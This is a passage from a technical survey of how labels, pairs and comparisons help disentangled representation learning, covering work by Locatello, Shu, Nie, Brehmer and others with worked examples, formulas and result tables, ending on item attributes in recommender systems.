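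$\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the ordinary VAE objective. $R_u$ is the penalty of whichever unsupervised method is in use, such as a penalty on total correlation. Both apply to every picture. $R_s$ applies only to the labelled ones, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. For $K$ labelled factors,

$$R_s(x,y) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[y_k\log s(\mu_k) + (1-y_k)\log\big(1-s(\mu_k)\big)\Big], \qquad s(\mu)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu}}.$$

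Here $y_k$ is the label of factor $k$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\mu_k$ is the encoder's mean for dimension $k$. The function $s$ maps that mean to the same range. If the model has ten dimensions and the data has five factors, the formula does not involve the other five dimensions.

Suppose the small red heart near the top left is one of the labelled pictures. Its labels might be 1 for shape (ellipse 0, square 0.5, heart 1), 1 for colour (red being the last colour on the list), 0.2 for size, 0.1 for horizontal position and 0.9 for vertical position. Partway through training, the encoder might give these means:

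| Factor | Label $y$ | Mean $\mu$ | $s(\mu)$ | Loss | $s(\mu)-y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| Colour | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| Size | 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Horizontal | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.21 | 0.63 |
| Vertical | 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The losses add up to 2.86. The last column is the slope of the loss with respect to $\mu$, so training on this picture pushes the horizontal dimension strongly down, pushes the colour dimension up, and leaves size and vertical position where they are. The loss for size is 0.50 even though the encoder gets the size exactly right, because 0.50 is the lowest value the formula can give for a label of 0.2.

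This formula is the cross-entropy, which normally compares a predicted probability with a yes-or-no outcome. The size of a heart isn't a probability, but Locatello and colleagues found that the formula still worked well, and significantly better than the squared difference between $s(\mu)$ and $y$. A likely reason is that the squared difference corrects large errors too slowly. If the label is 0 and $\mu$ is 4, the slope of the cross-entropy is 0.98, while that of the squared difference is only 0.03.

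So few labels can be enough because the model learns from the unlabelled pictures how pictures vary, and the labels are needed only to choose among solutions that already fit. The unlabelled pictures could not rule out the model turned by 45 degrees, but $R_s$ can, because in that model neither dimension can follow its own label. When Locatello and colleagues trained encoders on the labelled examples alone, without a decoder or a KL penalty, the factors were less well separated than in the models that also used unlabelled pictures.

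### Training against selection

Locatello and colleagues compared the two uses of labels by repeatedly drawing a data set and a test score at random and checking which approach had done better. For the training approach, they held back a tenth of the labels to choose its settings. With 100 perfect labels, training still did better in 70.5 per cent of the trials.

The size of the advantage depends on how the rival models were selected. Part of it arises because the SAP score selects models poorly when computed from 100 examples. The right-hand columns below compare each of the four methods with its unsupervised version, selected by MIG, and give the range across methods. These percentages have a standard error of 3 to 5 points.

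| Labels | Training wins overall, 100 labels | Wins against selection by MIG, 100 labels | Wins against selection by MIG, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 70.5% | 54–65% | 74–75% |
| Binned | 64.8% | 50–61% | 63–75% |
| Noisy | 67.5% | 50–63% | 64–73% |
| Partial | 50.0% | 34–48% | 47–69% |

With 100 perfect labels and a good score for selecting models, training on the labels has a modest advantage over using them for selection. With 1,000 labels the advantage is clear, because the extra labels improve training but help selection little. With only 100 labels covering only two factors, selection by MIG is better for all four methods. Across all the selection scores, training with partial labels did about as well as selection at 100 labels and won 62.6 per cent of the trials at 1,000.

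The cross-entropy also assumes that the order of the labels is meaningful, which is true of size and position but not of shape. Locatello and colleagues tested this assumption by shuffling the values of each factor, so that, for example, the code for "large" might fall between the codes for "small" and "medium". The separation scores ignore order, so shuffling could not affect them directly. But it did remove the advantage of training over selection by MIG. Training on 100 shuffled labels did worse than selection in 60 to 70 per cent of trials, depending on the method.

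### Why coarse labels are enough, and what the noise test covers

Locatello and colleagues recommend labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors exactly. Rough values can be enough to show which dimension goes with which factor, which is what separation requires. Someone who knows only that a heart is "small" or "large" can still see that dimension 3 rises with size and doesn't change with colour. Exact values can even make this harder, because they leave few examples of each value. Horizontal position in dSprites has 32 values, so 100 labelled pictures provide about three examples of each, while five bins would have about 20 each. Exact labels for only colour and size also can't show whether the model has mixed shape with position. However, the experiment did not hold labelling effort equal, so it doesn't establish how many coarse labels one exact label is worth.

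Training tolerates noise in the labels because the cross-entropy is linear in the label, so random errors act on average like a small change in the label. If one label in ten is a random value between 0 and 1, the average label for a picture whose true value is $y$ is $0.9y + 0.05$. A true 0 becomes 0.05 and a true 1 becomes 0.95, so the order is preserved.

Human labellers seldom make mistakes this easy to handle. If people tend to record distant objects as small, the average label for those pictures is wrong in a consistent direction, and collecting more labels doesn't correct it. The experiment did not test such errors.

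Its pictures also all came from controlled processes in which a few factors vary independently, whereas real attributes often occur together. The researchers knew the complete list of factors, even in the tests with partial labels, and used it to score the final results. A recommender has no such list, although the same loss can use item attributes as labels.

### Labels for the decoder

$R_s$ corrects the encoder directly but affects the decoder only through joint training, so it does not guarantee control. In 2020, two research groups tried to use the labels for control as well.

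Nie, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *An Improved Semi-Supervised VAE for Learning Disentangled Representations*, gave the decoder the true labels. Whenever a picture has labels, their method replaces the encoder's estimates with the labels $y$, adds the remaining dimensions $z$ as the encoder inferred them, and trains the decoder to rebuild the picture from the two. The extra loss is

$$R_{\mathrm{rep}} = -\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|y,z)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

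If the decoder draws a blue heart when the label is "red", the reconstruction is poor and training corrects the decoder.

They added this loss to three of the semi-supervised models of Locatello and colleagues and tested them on three synthetic data sets, with labels for 1 to 2.5 per cent of the pictures. In most cases, the MIG rose and the inferred labels moved closer to the true ones. The old and new models also differed in how well altered labels controlled the generated pictures. In one example, changing the colour label made the older model change the object's shape, while the new one changed its colour. The new model still got some wall colours wrong.

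One per cent of dSprites is more than 7,000 pictures, even though these percentages look as small as those of Locatello and colleagues. The gains are therefore weak evidence of how well label replacement would work with a hundred labelled pictures.

The other approach used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to make pictures and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. Nie, Karras and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Supervised StyleGAN for Disentanglement Learning*, started from StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic faces. Their generator receives random noise and a code with one entry per factor, and an encoder predicts the code from the generated picture. A code-recovery loss penalises the difference between the original and predicted codes. It needs no labels, because the code is known for every generated picture. A second loss compares the encoder's predictions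 with the labels of real pictures. A third loss uses blended pictures. If a picture is 70 per cent one image and 30 per cent another, the encoder should predict the same mixture of their codes.

They tested the method on two synthetic data sets of their own, Isaac3D, which shows a robot arm in a kitchen, and Falcor3D, which shows a living room under changing light. Labels for 0.25 per cent of Isaac3D, about 1,800 pictures, gave nearly the same results as labels for all of it. On Falcor3D, this took labels for 2.5 per cent of the pictures, or about 5,800.

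Nie and colleagues measured control as well as separation. They generated pictures from known codes, used another encoder trained on every label to predict the factors in those pictures, and calculated a MIG between the codes and the predictions. The table gives this control score next to the usual MIG, with 0.1 per cent of Isaac3D and 0.5 per cent of Falcor3D labelled.

| Version | Isaac3D, MIG | Isaac3D, control | Falcor3D, MIG | Falcor3D, control |
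|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 0.731 | – | 0.690 | – |
| Encoder alone, with blending | 0.834 | – | 0.701 | – |
| Full method | 0.812 | 0.965 | 0.704 | 0.754 |
| Code recovery added to the encoder's loss | 0.880 | 0.888 | 0.643 | 0.636 |
| Code recovery removed from the generator's loss | 0.719 | 0.130 | 0.680 | 0.034 |

Without the code-recovery loss (bottom row), the generator makes little use of the code and control almost disappears, but the encoder's MIG falls much less. Measuring only the encoder would have made the model look reasonably successful.

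Nie and colleagues also suggest that there may be a trade-off between separation and control, because adding code recovery to the encoder's loss on Isaac3D improved the MIG but reduced control. The evidence for a general trade-off is weak, since the same change reduced both scores on Falcor3D and the Isaac3D results varied a lot between runs.

An encoder trained only on labels does better here than it did for Locatello and colleagues, and with blending it matches or nearly matches the full method on MIG. It was trained on at least several hundred labels. But it cannot generate images, so it offers no control.

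### Matching a finished model

How many labels matching needs depends mostly on how well the finished model separated the factors.

Fokkema and colleagues match dimensions to concepts by regression. For concept $i$, they predict its labels from all $d$ dimensions at once and penalise every dimension that contributes:

$$\hat\beta_i = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{n}\|C_i - \Phi\beta\|^2 + \lambda\sqrt{p}\,\sum_{j=1}^{d}\|\beta^j\|.$$

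$C_i$ holds the concept's labels for $n$ examples. $\Phi$ holds the values of the dimensions, each expanded into $p$ features so that its relation to the concept can be nonlinear. The coefficients of dimension $j$ are $\beta^j$. Because the penalty applies to all the coefficients of a dimension together, it tends to set them all to zero for some dimensions. The norm of the estimated coefficients, $\|\hat\beta_i^j\|$, measures how strongly dimension $j$ is linked to the concept.

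Two concepts may have their strongest link to the same dimension. Suppose colour has a link of 0.9 to dimension 1 and 0.2 to dimension 2, while size has links of 0.6 and 0.5. Matching each concept separately would assign both to dimension 1. The method instead chooses the one-to-one assignment with the largest total link. It assigns colour to dimension 1 and size to dimension 2, for a total of 1.4, compared with 0.8 for the reverse assignment.

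Fokkema and colleagues proved that the number of labelled examples this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of dimensions. By their formula, going from 10 dimensions to 100 takes about 40 per cent more examples if $p$ is 1, the permitted chance of error is 5 per cent and the other quantities stay fixed. Each example needs a label for every concept. The theorem also assumes that each concept already corresponds to exactly one dimension and that correlations between dimensions are below about 0.07. In their experiments, the method tolerated much higher correlations.

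The experiments apply the matching method to several models that use extra information, such as time or actions, to identify the factors. The error columns give the share of wrong matches for the linear version of the method.

| Model and data | Error, 10 labels | Error, 20 labels | Error, 100 labels | Error, 1,000 labels | Variance explained, 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE, synthetic time series | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
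| iVAE, same time series | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 28% |
| iVAE, rendered images | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| CITRIS-VAE, rendered images | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% | 44% |

Twenty labels were enough to match the ten factors correctly in one of the two time-series models, but the other still had a few errors with a thousand labels for the same factors. Even a correctly matched dimension can measure its concept poorly. With 10,000 labels, every iVAE dimension for the time series had the right name, but on average the dimensions explained only 28 per cent of the variance in their concepts. In a recommender, a dimension correctly named "horror" that explained so little of the variance would often give a poor estimate of how much a particular person likes horror.

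Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, built a matching step into a benchmark for video, audio and time series. Some factors in these sequences stay constant, such as a character's hair colour, while others change over time, such as its movement, and one factor may occupy several dimensions. People used to match dimensions to factors by hand, but the benchmark offers two automatic methods. The first trains a classifier to predict each factor from the latent vector and notes which dimensions it relies on. The second swaps some dimensions between two examples, decodes the results and uses a separate classifier to identify what changed. Swapping tests whether the dimensions control a factor, while the first method tests only whether they carry information about it. Swapping is also slower, and all the reported results use the first method.

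On animated characters, automatic matching did slightly better than matching by hand. One score for changing selected factors rose from 0.69 to 0.70 and another from 0.67 to 0.71. However, the automatic step uses labels for the whole data set, so this is evidence that matching can be automated, but not that it can be done with few labels.

### Where realistic data stand

The best model in that benchmark averaged 0.95 on animated characters and 0.96 on coloured solids, but only 0.55 on synthesised music and 0.42 on air-quality records from Beijing, where a plain VAE did equally well. Barami and colleagues then trained the best model on real videos of people talking. When they swapped the dimensions for a speaker's sex, the change was partly visible, but the picture was blurry and the background also changed. They blame the VAE-style architecture, which sacrifices image quality for separation,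 and expect similar failures from the other methods they tested.

They also tried to get labels more cheaply by using GPT-4o, a model that takes both images and text, to list the factors in the talking-face videos and label each video. On 100 videos, its labels matched human labels 99 per cent of the time for glasses and 92 per cent for background colour, but only 65 per cent for age group and 63 per cent for shirt colour. Some of the mismatches are on pictures that people also find ambiguous. Still, the error rates for age and shirt colour are well above the 10 per cent that Locatello and colleagues tested, and a model's mistakes are unlikely to be random.

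Earlier results on photographs of faces relied largely on inspection. Nie and colleagues applied their StyleGAN method to CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They used labels for only 0.5 per cent of the photographs, but that still amounts to about 1,000 faces with 40 answers each, or some 40,000 labels. The attributes appeared to change smoothly and separately, though the researchers judged this only by eye. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) takes on a narrower task with far more supervision. It separates a single attribute, glasses, from everything else in CelebA faces, and all 35,712 images in the experiment are labelled for it. When the model rebuilds faces without the part of the representation that encodes glasses, they all have the same in-between "pseudo-glasses", whether or not the person wore any.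 This is the intended result, since the rest of the representation should hold no information about glasses.

Another way to deal with the shortage of labels is to train a model on synthetic pictures and transfer it to real ones. Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024), in *Transferring disentangled representations*, did this with models trained on pairs of synthetic pictures that differed in one factor. In one test, they transferred from coloured two-dimensional shapes to photographs of 51 kinds of household object. A classifier that used the whole latent vector identified the object 86.4 per cent of the time, but one that used only the most relevant dimension did so 36.7 per cent of the time. The MIG was only 0.018. The representation still contained information about the object, but that information was no longer concentrated in one dimension. Further training on unlabelled photographs hardly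 helped. Factors that looked similar in both data sets, such as size, transferred better.

*Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) reports better results with a similar transfer to real microscope images, where the factors are fewer and more controlled. Giving the model features from an existing image network instead of raw pixels raised classification accuracy considerably. The separation of factors is harder to check in these images because some or all of the true factors are unknown.

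Newer generative methods have improved results on the old benchmarks. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) trains classifiers on finished representations and measures how much accuracy they lose when labels are scarce. On Shapes3D, classifiers trained with 100 labels on the new method's representations kept 89.0 per cent of the accuracy they reached with 10,000, compared with 86.3 per cent for a competing method. But a classifier can combine all the dimensions, so this measures how easily it can predict the factors from the whole vector. The figure can be high even if no single dimension has a clear meaning. The test images are again artificial.

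Nearly all of this work assumes that someone already knows what to label. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) acknowledges that its method, like most earlier ones, makes this assumption, and that the factors in real data may be unknown or much more complicated than a list of attributes or objects. It also says that methods with theoretical guarantees work only on simple data, while methods like its own perform well but have no such guarantees.

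## Pairs, groups and comparisons instead of labels

People often find it easier to compare two examples than to measure one. Almost anyone could point to the larger of two hearts, but few people could place a heart's size on a scale from 0 to 1. Weak supervision uses judgements like this instead of factor values.

| Signal | What someone records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled pair | These two examples agree in some factors, but nobody knows which | Two nearby frames of a video |
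| Group | These examples have one factor in common | Photographs of the same person |
| Change pair | These two examples differ only in a chosen factor | One chair in two colours |
| Rank pair | This example has more of a chosen factor than that one | The larger of two hearts |
| Presence or absence | This item has an attribute and that one lacks it | A dress tagged "floral" |

### Groups with something in common

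*Multi-Level Variational Autoencoder* (Bouchacourt, Tomioka and Nowozin, 2017) divides the latent vector into two parts. The "content" part has a single value shared by all examples in a group, while the "style" part can differ for each example. If each group contains photographs of one person, content should hold whatever stays the same across them, and style should hold the rest, such as lighting.

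The encoder estimates the content from each photograph separately, as a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\Sigma_i$. The model then multiplies these distributions:

$$\Sigma_G^{-1} = \sum_{i}\Sigma_i^{-1}, \qquad \mu_G = \Sigma_G\sum_{i}\Sigma_i^{-1}\mu_i.$$

The pooled estimate gives more weight to confident estimates, and each extra photograph makes it more certain. An encoder that puts lighting into the content part does badly, because one pooled value cannot fit photographs taken in different light.

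Bouchacourt and colleagues' model needs no label for what the members of a group have in common. It can also handle groups that were absent from training, which a model trained on a fixed list of names cannot do. They trained it on about 401,000 photographs of 48,880 celebrities and tested it on other people. However, grouping only separates content from style, and nothing in the objective separates, say, face shape from eye colour within the content part.

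### The adaptive pair method

In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello and colleagues used pairs of observations known only to differ in some factors and agree in others. For example, between two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm, a few joints have probably moved and the rest have not, but nobody has recorded which.

Suppose a pair consists of the small red heart near the top left and a blue heart of the same size and height, further to the right. The encoder gives each picture a mean and a standard deviation for every dimension. The method then measures how far apart the two distributions are in each dimension, using the KL divergence:

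$$\delta_i = \log\frac{\sigma_{2,i}}{\sigma_{1,i}} + \frac{\sigma_{1,i}^2 + (\mu_{1,i}-\mu_{2,i})^2}{2\sigma_{2,i}^2} - \frac12.$$

Partway through training, a model with five dimensions might give these values, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Dimension | Red heart | Blue heart | $\delta_i$ | Judged | Means after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 (0.5) | 1.0 (0.5) | 0.08 | shared | 1.10 and 1.10 |
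| 2 | 1.5 (0.3) | −0.6 (0.3) | 24.50 | changed | 1.50 and −0.60 |
| 3 | −0.8 (0.4) | −0.6 (0.4) | 0.13 | shared | −0.70 and −0.70 |
| 4 | −1.1 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.2) | 18.00 | changed | −1.10 and 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.9 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.4) | 0.60 | shared | 0.75 and 0.75 |

The threshold lies halfway between the largest and the smallest divergence:

$$\tau = \tfrac12\big(\max_i\delta_i + \min_i\delta_i\big) = \tfrac12(24.50+0.08) = 12.29.$$

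Dimensions 1, 3 and 5 fall below the threshold, so the method treats them as shared and gives both pictures the same distribution in each of them. One version, Ada-GVAE, averages the two means and averages the two variances. Another, Ada-ML-VAE, multiplies the two distributions, as Bouchacourt and colleagues do. In dimension 5 this would give a mean of 0.84 instead of 0.75, because the encoder gave the red heart a smaller variance.

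The method then samples a latent vector for each picture, and the decoder has to reconstruct the red heart from one and the blue heart from the other. Training maximises the β-VAE objective summed over both pictures.

Averaging discourages the encoder from spreading one change over several dimensions. In the model whose colour and size dimensions are turned by 45 degrees, a pair that differs only by one unit of colour differs by 0.71 in both dimensions. If it is known that only one factor changed, the method keeps one of these differences and removes the other by averaging. The decoder then receives two vectors that differ by half a unit of colour and half a unit of size, so the reconstructions are wrong. The threshold is more lenient and would average neither dimension in this case, because they differ equally, but after a turn of 30 degrees it would average the one with the smaller difference.

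The threshold can also miss a real change. If the blue heart stood only half as far to the right, dimension 4 would have a divergence of 4.5, and the method would give both hearts the same horizontal position. Even when the encoder separates the factors, the threshold finds the right number of changes only if every changed dimension has at least half the divergence of the most changed one. Locatello and colleagues omit this condition when they remark that the threshold always finds the right number once the factors are separated.

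### What the pairs must contain

Locatello and colleagues proved that pairs of pictures can determine the dimensions up to their order and a stretching of each scale, which single pictures cannot do without further assumptions. Their theorem assumes independent, continuous factors, a smooth and invertible decoder, unlimited data, and a known number $k$ of changed factors that is the same for every pair. The set of shared factors must also vary, so that each factor is the only one common to some two of the possible sets. With five factors and $k=2$, some pairs might share shape, colour and size, while others share size and the two positions. The learned dimensions must fit both patterns, and only size belongs to both sets, so one dimension must represent size alone.

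Two sets of $d-k$ factors, out of $d$, can overlap in a single factor only if $k \geq (d-1)/2$. With five factors, the condition rules out pairs that differ in just one factor, even though the method works best on those pairs. The method can still work on them because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. An earlier step of the proof separates the changed factors from the shared ones, which already isolates the changed factor when there is only one.

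The experiments compared 6,000 weakly supervised models with 9,000 unsupervised ones on five data sets, including MPI3D, which contains photographs of a real robot arm. To make a pair, the researchers redrew some of a picture's recorded factor values at random and used the picture with the new values as the second of the pair. The table gives median scores for the experiments in which the number of redrawn factors varied from pair to pair. For the unsupervised models, it shows the best of six methods on each score.

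| Data set | DCI disentanglement, best unsupervised | DCI disentanglement, Ada-GVAE | MIG, best unsupervised | MIG, Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| SmallNORB | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Cars3D | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Shapes3D | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| MPI3D | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

Using pairs raised DCI disentanglement considerably on four of the five data sets, but MIG barely changed on three of the five. Separation was nearly complete only on Shapes3D.

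The pairs also let researchers choose a good model without labels. Models that reconstructed the pairs well tended to have better separation scores, whereas reconstruction error had helped little in choosing among models trained on single pictures. A β of 1 usually worked best, so the pairs seem to replace the heavier penalty that unsupervised methods need.

Scores were highest when only one factor changed and fell as more changed, until the method did little better than an ordinary β-VAE. Locatello and colleagues also gave group-based models the identity of one factor that had changed. This generally helped when no other factor had changed, but when others had, the incomplete information made the models worse, especially on data sets with many factors.

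### Consistency and restrictiveness

If someone knows which factor a pair shares, the pair can support a guarantee about that factor. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) works out which guarantees are possible by splitting disentanglement into two properties. Suppose dimension $z_1$ is meant to represent size. It is *consistent* with size if fixing $z_1$ keeps size fixed, whatever the other dimensions do. It is *restricted* to size if changing $z_1$ alone changes only size.

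For a set $I$ of dimensions and their factors, let $g$ be the decoder and $e^*$ an ideal instrument that reads the true factors from a picture. The two properties are

$$C(I):\quad \mathbb{E}\,\big\|e^*_I\big(g(z_I, z_{\setminus I})\big) - e^*_I\big(g(z_I, z'_{\setminus I})\big)\big\|^2 = 0,$$

$$R(I):\quad \mathbb{E}\,\big\|e^*_{\setminus I}\big(g(z_I, z_{\setminus I})\big) - e^*_{\setminus I}\big(g(z'_I, z_{\setminus I})\big)\big\|^2 = 0,$$

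where $\setminus I$ means everything outside $I$ and a prime marks values drawn afresh. A dimension disentangles its factor if both properties hold.

Someone needs consistency to read a dimension and restrictiveness to move it without side effects, but a dimension can have either property without the other. If a decoder sets size from $z_1$ and colour from $z_1+z_2$, then $z_1$ is consistent because it reliably indicates size, but raising it also changes the colour, so it is not restrictive. If size depends on $z_1+z_2$ and colour on $z_2$ alone, then $z_1$ is restrictive because moving it changes only size, but it is not consistent because size cannot be read from $z_1$ alone.

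| Supervision for size | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Restricted labelling: the size in every picture | Consistency |
| Share pairing: pairs that agree in size while other factors vary | Consistency |
| Rank pairing: which of two pictures has the larger size | Consistency |
| Change pairing: pairs that differ only in size | Restrictiveness |

Share pairing and change pairing are both forms of match pairing, in which someone knows which factors the two examples share. No form of supervision in the table guarantees both properties for a single factor. Even exact size labels for every picture do not guarantee that changing the size dimension will leave the colour unchanged.

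Guarantees for different factors can be combined. Shu and colleagues proved these rules, among others:

$$C(I) \Leftrightarrow R(\setminus I), \qquad C(I)\wedge C(J) \Rightarrow C(I\cup J), \qquad R(I)\wedge R(J) \Rightarrow R(I\cap J).$$

Suppose the only factors are size, shape and colour. Consistency for shape and for colour gives consistency for the two together, which is the same as restrictiveness for size. The same argument gives restrictiveness for shape and for colour, so labels, share pairs or rank pairs that cover every factor guarantee full disentanglement. The last rule is useful when nobody can change one factor at a time. If position is also a factor, pairs that differ in colour and size, combined with pairs that differ in size and position, guarantee restrictiveness for size.

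These guarantees apply to a model that reproduces the distribution of the pairs exactly, so they don't indicate how many pairs are enough. Real data also contain factors that nobody can supervise, such as the background of a photograph. Shu and colleagues collect these in one extra "nuisance" variable, but this gives a weaker form of restrictiveness, in which changing the size dimension may also change the background.

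To test the theory, the researchers trained 864 GANs on Shapes3D with supervision aimed at one factor at a time. The results generally matched the predictions, but one of six tests of overlapping change pairs did not, which they traced to a discriminator setting.

Consistency and restrictiveness also rose and fell together far more than the theory requires. Shu and colleagues attribute this correlation to the networks' own tendencies, and think it has misled people into believing that labels for one factor are enough to disentangle it. They found exceptions among older unsupervised models. In one, holding one dimension constant kept an object's colour the same, but changing that dimension changed the object's shape as well as its colour.

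The GANs trained with share, change or rank pairs for every factor had consistently high MIG. On some data sets they did better than a GAN trained with all the labels.

### From presence or absence to more and less

A shopper looking at a white dress may want one that is a little more floral. Shops rarely record how floral a dress is, only whether it is tagged "floral". In *Controllable Gradient Item Retrieval*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to produce graded sequences of items from such tags.

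Their method uses a VAE trained on users' choices to learn a vector $h_i$ for each item. It also turns pre-trained word vectors into a sparse vector $F(t)$ for each tag $t$. It then takes pairs of items whose tags differ in exactly one respect. If dress $i$ is not tagged "floral" and dress $i'$ is, training brings

$$h_i + \gamma\,F(\text{floral})$$

close to $h_{i'}$, with $\gamma$ fixed at 1. To answer a request for something more floral, the system starts from the white dress, raises $\gamma$ in steps of 0.1 and keeps the top-ranked item at each step.

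Wang and colleagues tested the method on two MovieLens collections of film ratings, each with 1,086 tags, and on data from Alibaba's online shop with 465,573 users, 102,746 items and 263 tags. The film data include a graded relevance score for each film and tag, which the researchers used to check the sequences. The shop data have no such scores, so the researchers measured the share of the top 100 items that had the requested tag.

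They measured how often the target item appeared in the top 20 and adapted the two properties from Shu and colleagues into scores for sequences. The consistency score is the share of steps at which the relevance of the requested tag moves in the right direction. The restrictiveness score is meant to show whether other tags stay the same as the requested tag changes. The strongest competing method was TIRG, an image search method that they adapted to items.

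| Data | Method | Target in top 20 | Consistency | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | New method | 6.3% | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Alibaba | TIRG | 5.8% | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| MovieLens-25M | New method | 44.1% | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| MovieLens-25M | TIRG | 43.3% | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| MovieLens-20M | New method | 49.9% | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| MovieLens-20M | TIRG | 47.3% | 0.31 | 0.73 |

The new method is ahead throughout, but the sequences are not very smooth. The tag's relevance changed in the requested direction in only 34 to 39 per cent of steps. This may be partly because a step that returns the same film counts as a failure.

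The restrictiveness scores overstate restrictiveness because rises and falls in another tag's relevance cancel out. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a tag whose relevance changed at random would score close to a perfect 1.

The VAE contributed more than the sparse tag vectors did. On MovieLens-25M, replacing the VAE with an ordinary network lowered restrictiveness from 0.90 to 0.74. Removing the sparsity penalty lowered it only to 0.88 and slightly improved the share of targets in the top 20.

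Wang and colleagues argue that their pairs are a binary kind of rank pair, and that the theorem of Shu and colleagues therefore guarantees consistency for every tag and thus full disentanglement. This applies the theorem too broadly, because two floral dresses both have the tag, so the training data contain no comparison of how floral they are. The graded sequence is an extrapolation from "absent" and "present", and only the measured scores can show whether it works. The method also allows tags to share dimensions, so "more floral" is a movement along several dimensions. One advantage is that each movement already has a name, because the tags are words.

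### When one factor affects another

The adaptive method assumes that the factors are independent, but one factor can affect another, as when pressing a switch turns on a lamp. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) studied pairs of pictures taken before and after an unknown intervention in such a system. In this set-up, each factor depends on its causes and on its own random noise. Switching on one light may cause two others to come on, so three factors change in the picture, but the noise terms of the other two stay the same because those lights are responding as usual. The model therefore encodes the noise terms, finds the one that changed, and learns how the factors follow from them.

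Brehmer and colleagues proved that pairs of pictures from before and after an intervention determine both the factors and the causal links between them, up to the order of the factors and a stretching of each one's scale. The result requires that the factors be continuous and that each intervention set at most one of them, regardless of its usual causes. Every factor must be set in some pairs, and all other noise must stay the same between the two pictures.

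They compared DCI disentanglement with that of a β-VAE and of a pair-based VAE that resembles the adaptive method and assumes independent factors.

| Data | Causal model | Pair-based VAE | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional points | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Rendered objects under a spotlight | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Robot arm and connected lights | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

On the robot arm pictures, the pair-based VAE identified the intervention target with an accuracy of 1.00 but still mixed the factors. The causal model worked reliably only with up to about ten factors, and it had difficulty when the lights could only be on or off.

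Causal links also complicate control, because a user might reasonably want either of two results. Changing only the arm's dimension moves the arm in the picture and leaves the lights as they were, while simulating an intervention on the arm moves it and also turns on the lights it touches.

Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026), on causal representation learning, does not require each intervention to affect a single factor and cut it off from its causes, but it guarantees only that blocks of factors are separate from one another. Pairs are not always necessary either. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes an earlier result that uses unpaired data from unknown interventions on single factors, provided that the factors are normally distributed and affect one another linearly.

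*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies the pair setting to language models. For example, the two texts in a pair might describe spectacle frames that differ in colour and material but have the same shape. The method subtracts the model's internal vector for one text from its vector for the other, which cancels whatever the texts have in common. It then trains an autoencoder to reconstruct the difference using as few changed concepts as possible.

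If the language model represents concepts linearly, this method identifies a direction for each concept that varies, up to order and scale. The pairs must be diverse enough that, for each concept, every other concept changes in at least one pair that leaves the first unchanged. Pairs can meet this condition even if each one changes all but one concept, so the theory does not require the small changes that suited the adaptive method. The method cannot separate two concepts that always change together. Joshi and colleagues report that it recovered concepts from several language models and did better than ordinary sparse autoencoders in many settings.

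### Who supplies the pairs

None of the methods that use unlabelled pairs names the dimensions, so someone still has to inspect them or match them to a few labelled examples. Share, change and rank pairs come with a name only because whoever built them could already recognise the factor. *Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026) states that its method learns coordinates for concepts that people have already identified and does not discover unknown factors.

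Most of the pairs in these experiments came from data sets with complete records of the factors, so the researchers could make sure every factor changed often enough. Brehmer and colleagues concede that real sequences are unlikely to match their before-and-after set-up exactly.

Pairs that are easy to collect may also separate fewer factors than expected. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) groups recordings of physical systems by the system that produced them, so two recordings in a group share every factor and differ only in their starting conditions. The paper cites the pair theorem of Locatello and colleagues to conclude that this determines each latent dimension up to order and sign. With more than one factor, the theorem does not support that conclusion, because it requires the set of shared factors to vary from pair to pair. Pairs that always share every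 factor can separate the factors from the starting conditions, but not from one another.

More data can sometimes replace careful pairing. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) presents a method for finding the part of a language model's internal vector that carries a particular variable. An established method, DAS, uses chosen pairs of prompts. It copies part of the vector from one prompt to the other and checks the result against a known correct answer. The new method uses no chosen pairs or known answers, and copies from a larger pool of prompts. The two methods performed equally well with the same data and training budget.

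## Item attributes as labels in recommender systems

A film site records which films each person rated, but not the tastes behind those ratings. A VAE trained on these records can learn that people who watch one group of films also tend to watch another, and it may encode that pattern in a latent dimension, but a label such as "horror" has to come from another source. A person can label the colour in a picture by looking at it, but can't tell how much a user likes suspense from a row of 20,000 ones and zeros.

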